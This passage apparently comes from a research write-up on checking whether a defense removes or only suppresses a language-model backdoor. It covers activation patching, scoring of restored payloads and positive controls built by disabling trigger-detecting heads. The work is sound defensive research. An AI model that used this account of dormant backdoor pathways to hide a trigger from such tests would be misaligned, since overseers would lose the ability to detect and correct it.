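These experiments tested suppression by changing activations while the backdoored model ran. They did not patch activations into a defended model. Exact matching overstated how completely the backdoor was suppressed, and in a patching test the same error would understate how much of it had returned. If a patch turned every answer into "We are sorry. We cannot help with that", none of those answers would count as recovery under exact matching.

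The behavioral score is not a safe replacement in a patching test because it counts every bad answer as a success for the attack, so a patch that broke the defended model would get a high score. A better score would count refusals of any wording separately from other bad answers. Reworded refusals are evidence that the payload has returned only if the control donors described earlier do not produce them too.

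### A positive control

An experimenter can guard against all these errors by first running the test on a model in which the backdoor is known to be suppressed but not removed. If the patch doesn't restore the payload there, its failure in the defended model isn't evidence that the backdoor is gone.

The simplest positive control is a copy of the backdoored model in which the experimenter has disabled a few heads that detect the trigger or carry its signal. If this brings ASR to zero, the backdoor is only suppressed, because every later component still has its original weights. Patching the whole residual stream at every position, just after the disabled heads, must therefore bring the payload back. If it doesn't, the software, the positions or the scoring is probably wrong. Once the full patch works, the experimenter can test whether narrower patches, such as patches of single heads, also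 detect the surviving pathway.

This control is easier than most real cases because disabling a few heads does not change the model's internal representations. For a more realistic test, the experimenter can first fine-tune the backdoored model on ordinary data until its weights have changed about as much as the defended model's, check that the trigger still works, and only then disable the heads. The donor should remain the original backdoored model. If the patch works without the extra fine-tuning but fails with it, the failure is probably due to changed representations, and the experimenter can test whether a learned map corrects for the change.

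A control produced by an actual defense would be even better. The pirate-trained models from the *Sleeper Agents* replication are good candidates because retraining revived their backdoor, although the retraining may have rebuilt part of the pathway instead of only uncovering it.

The control should use the same donor, prompts, layers, positions and score as the main test, and enough prompts to detect a partial recovery. If a patch restores the payload on none of 20 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The experimenter can also weaken the signal by different amounts across several controls, at one or more places, to find the faintest dormant pathway the test can detect. If the patch restores the payload when the defense has cut one attention head but not when it has weakened twenty heads, a failed patch rules out only the first kind of suppression.
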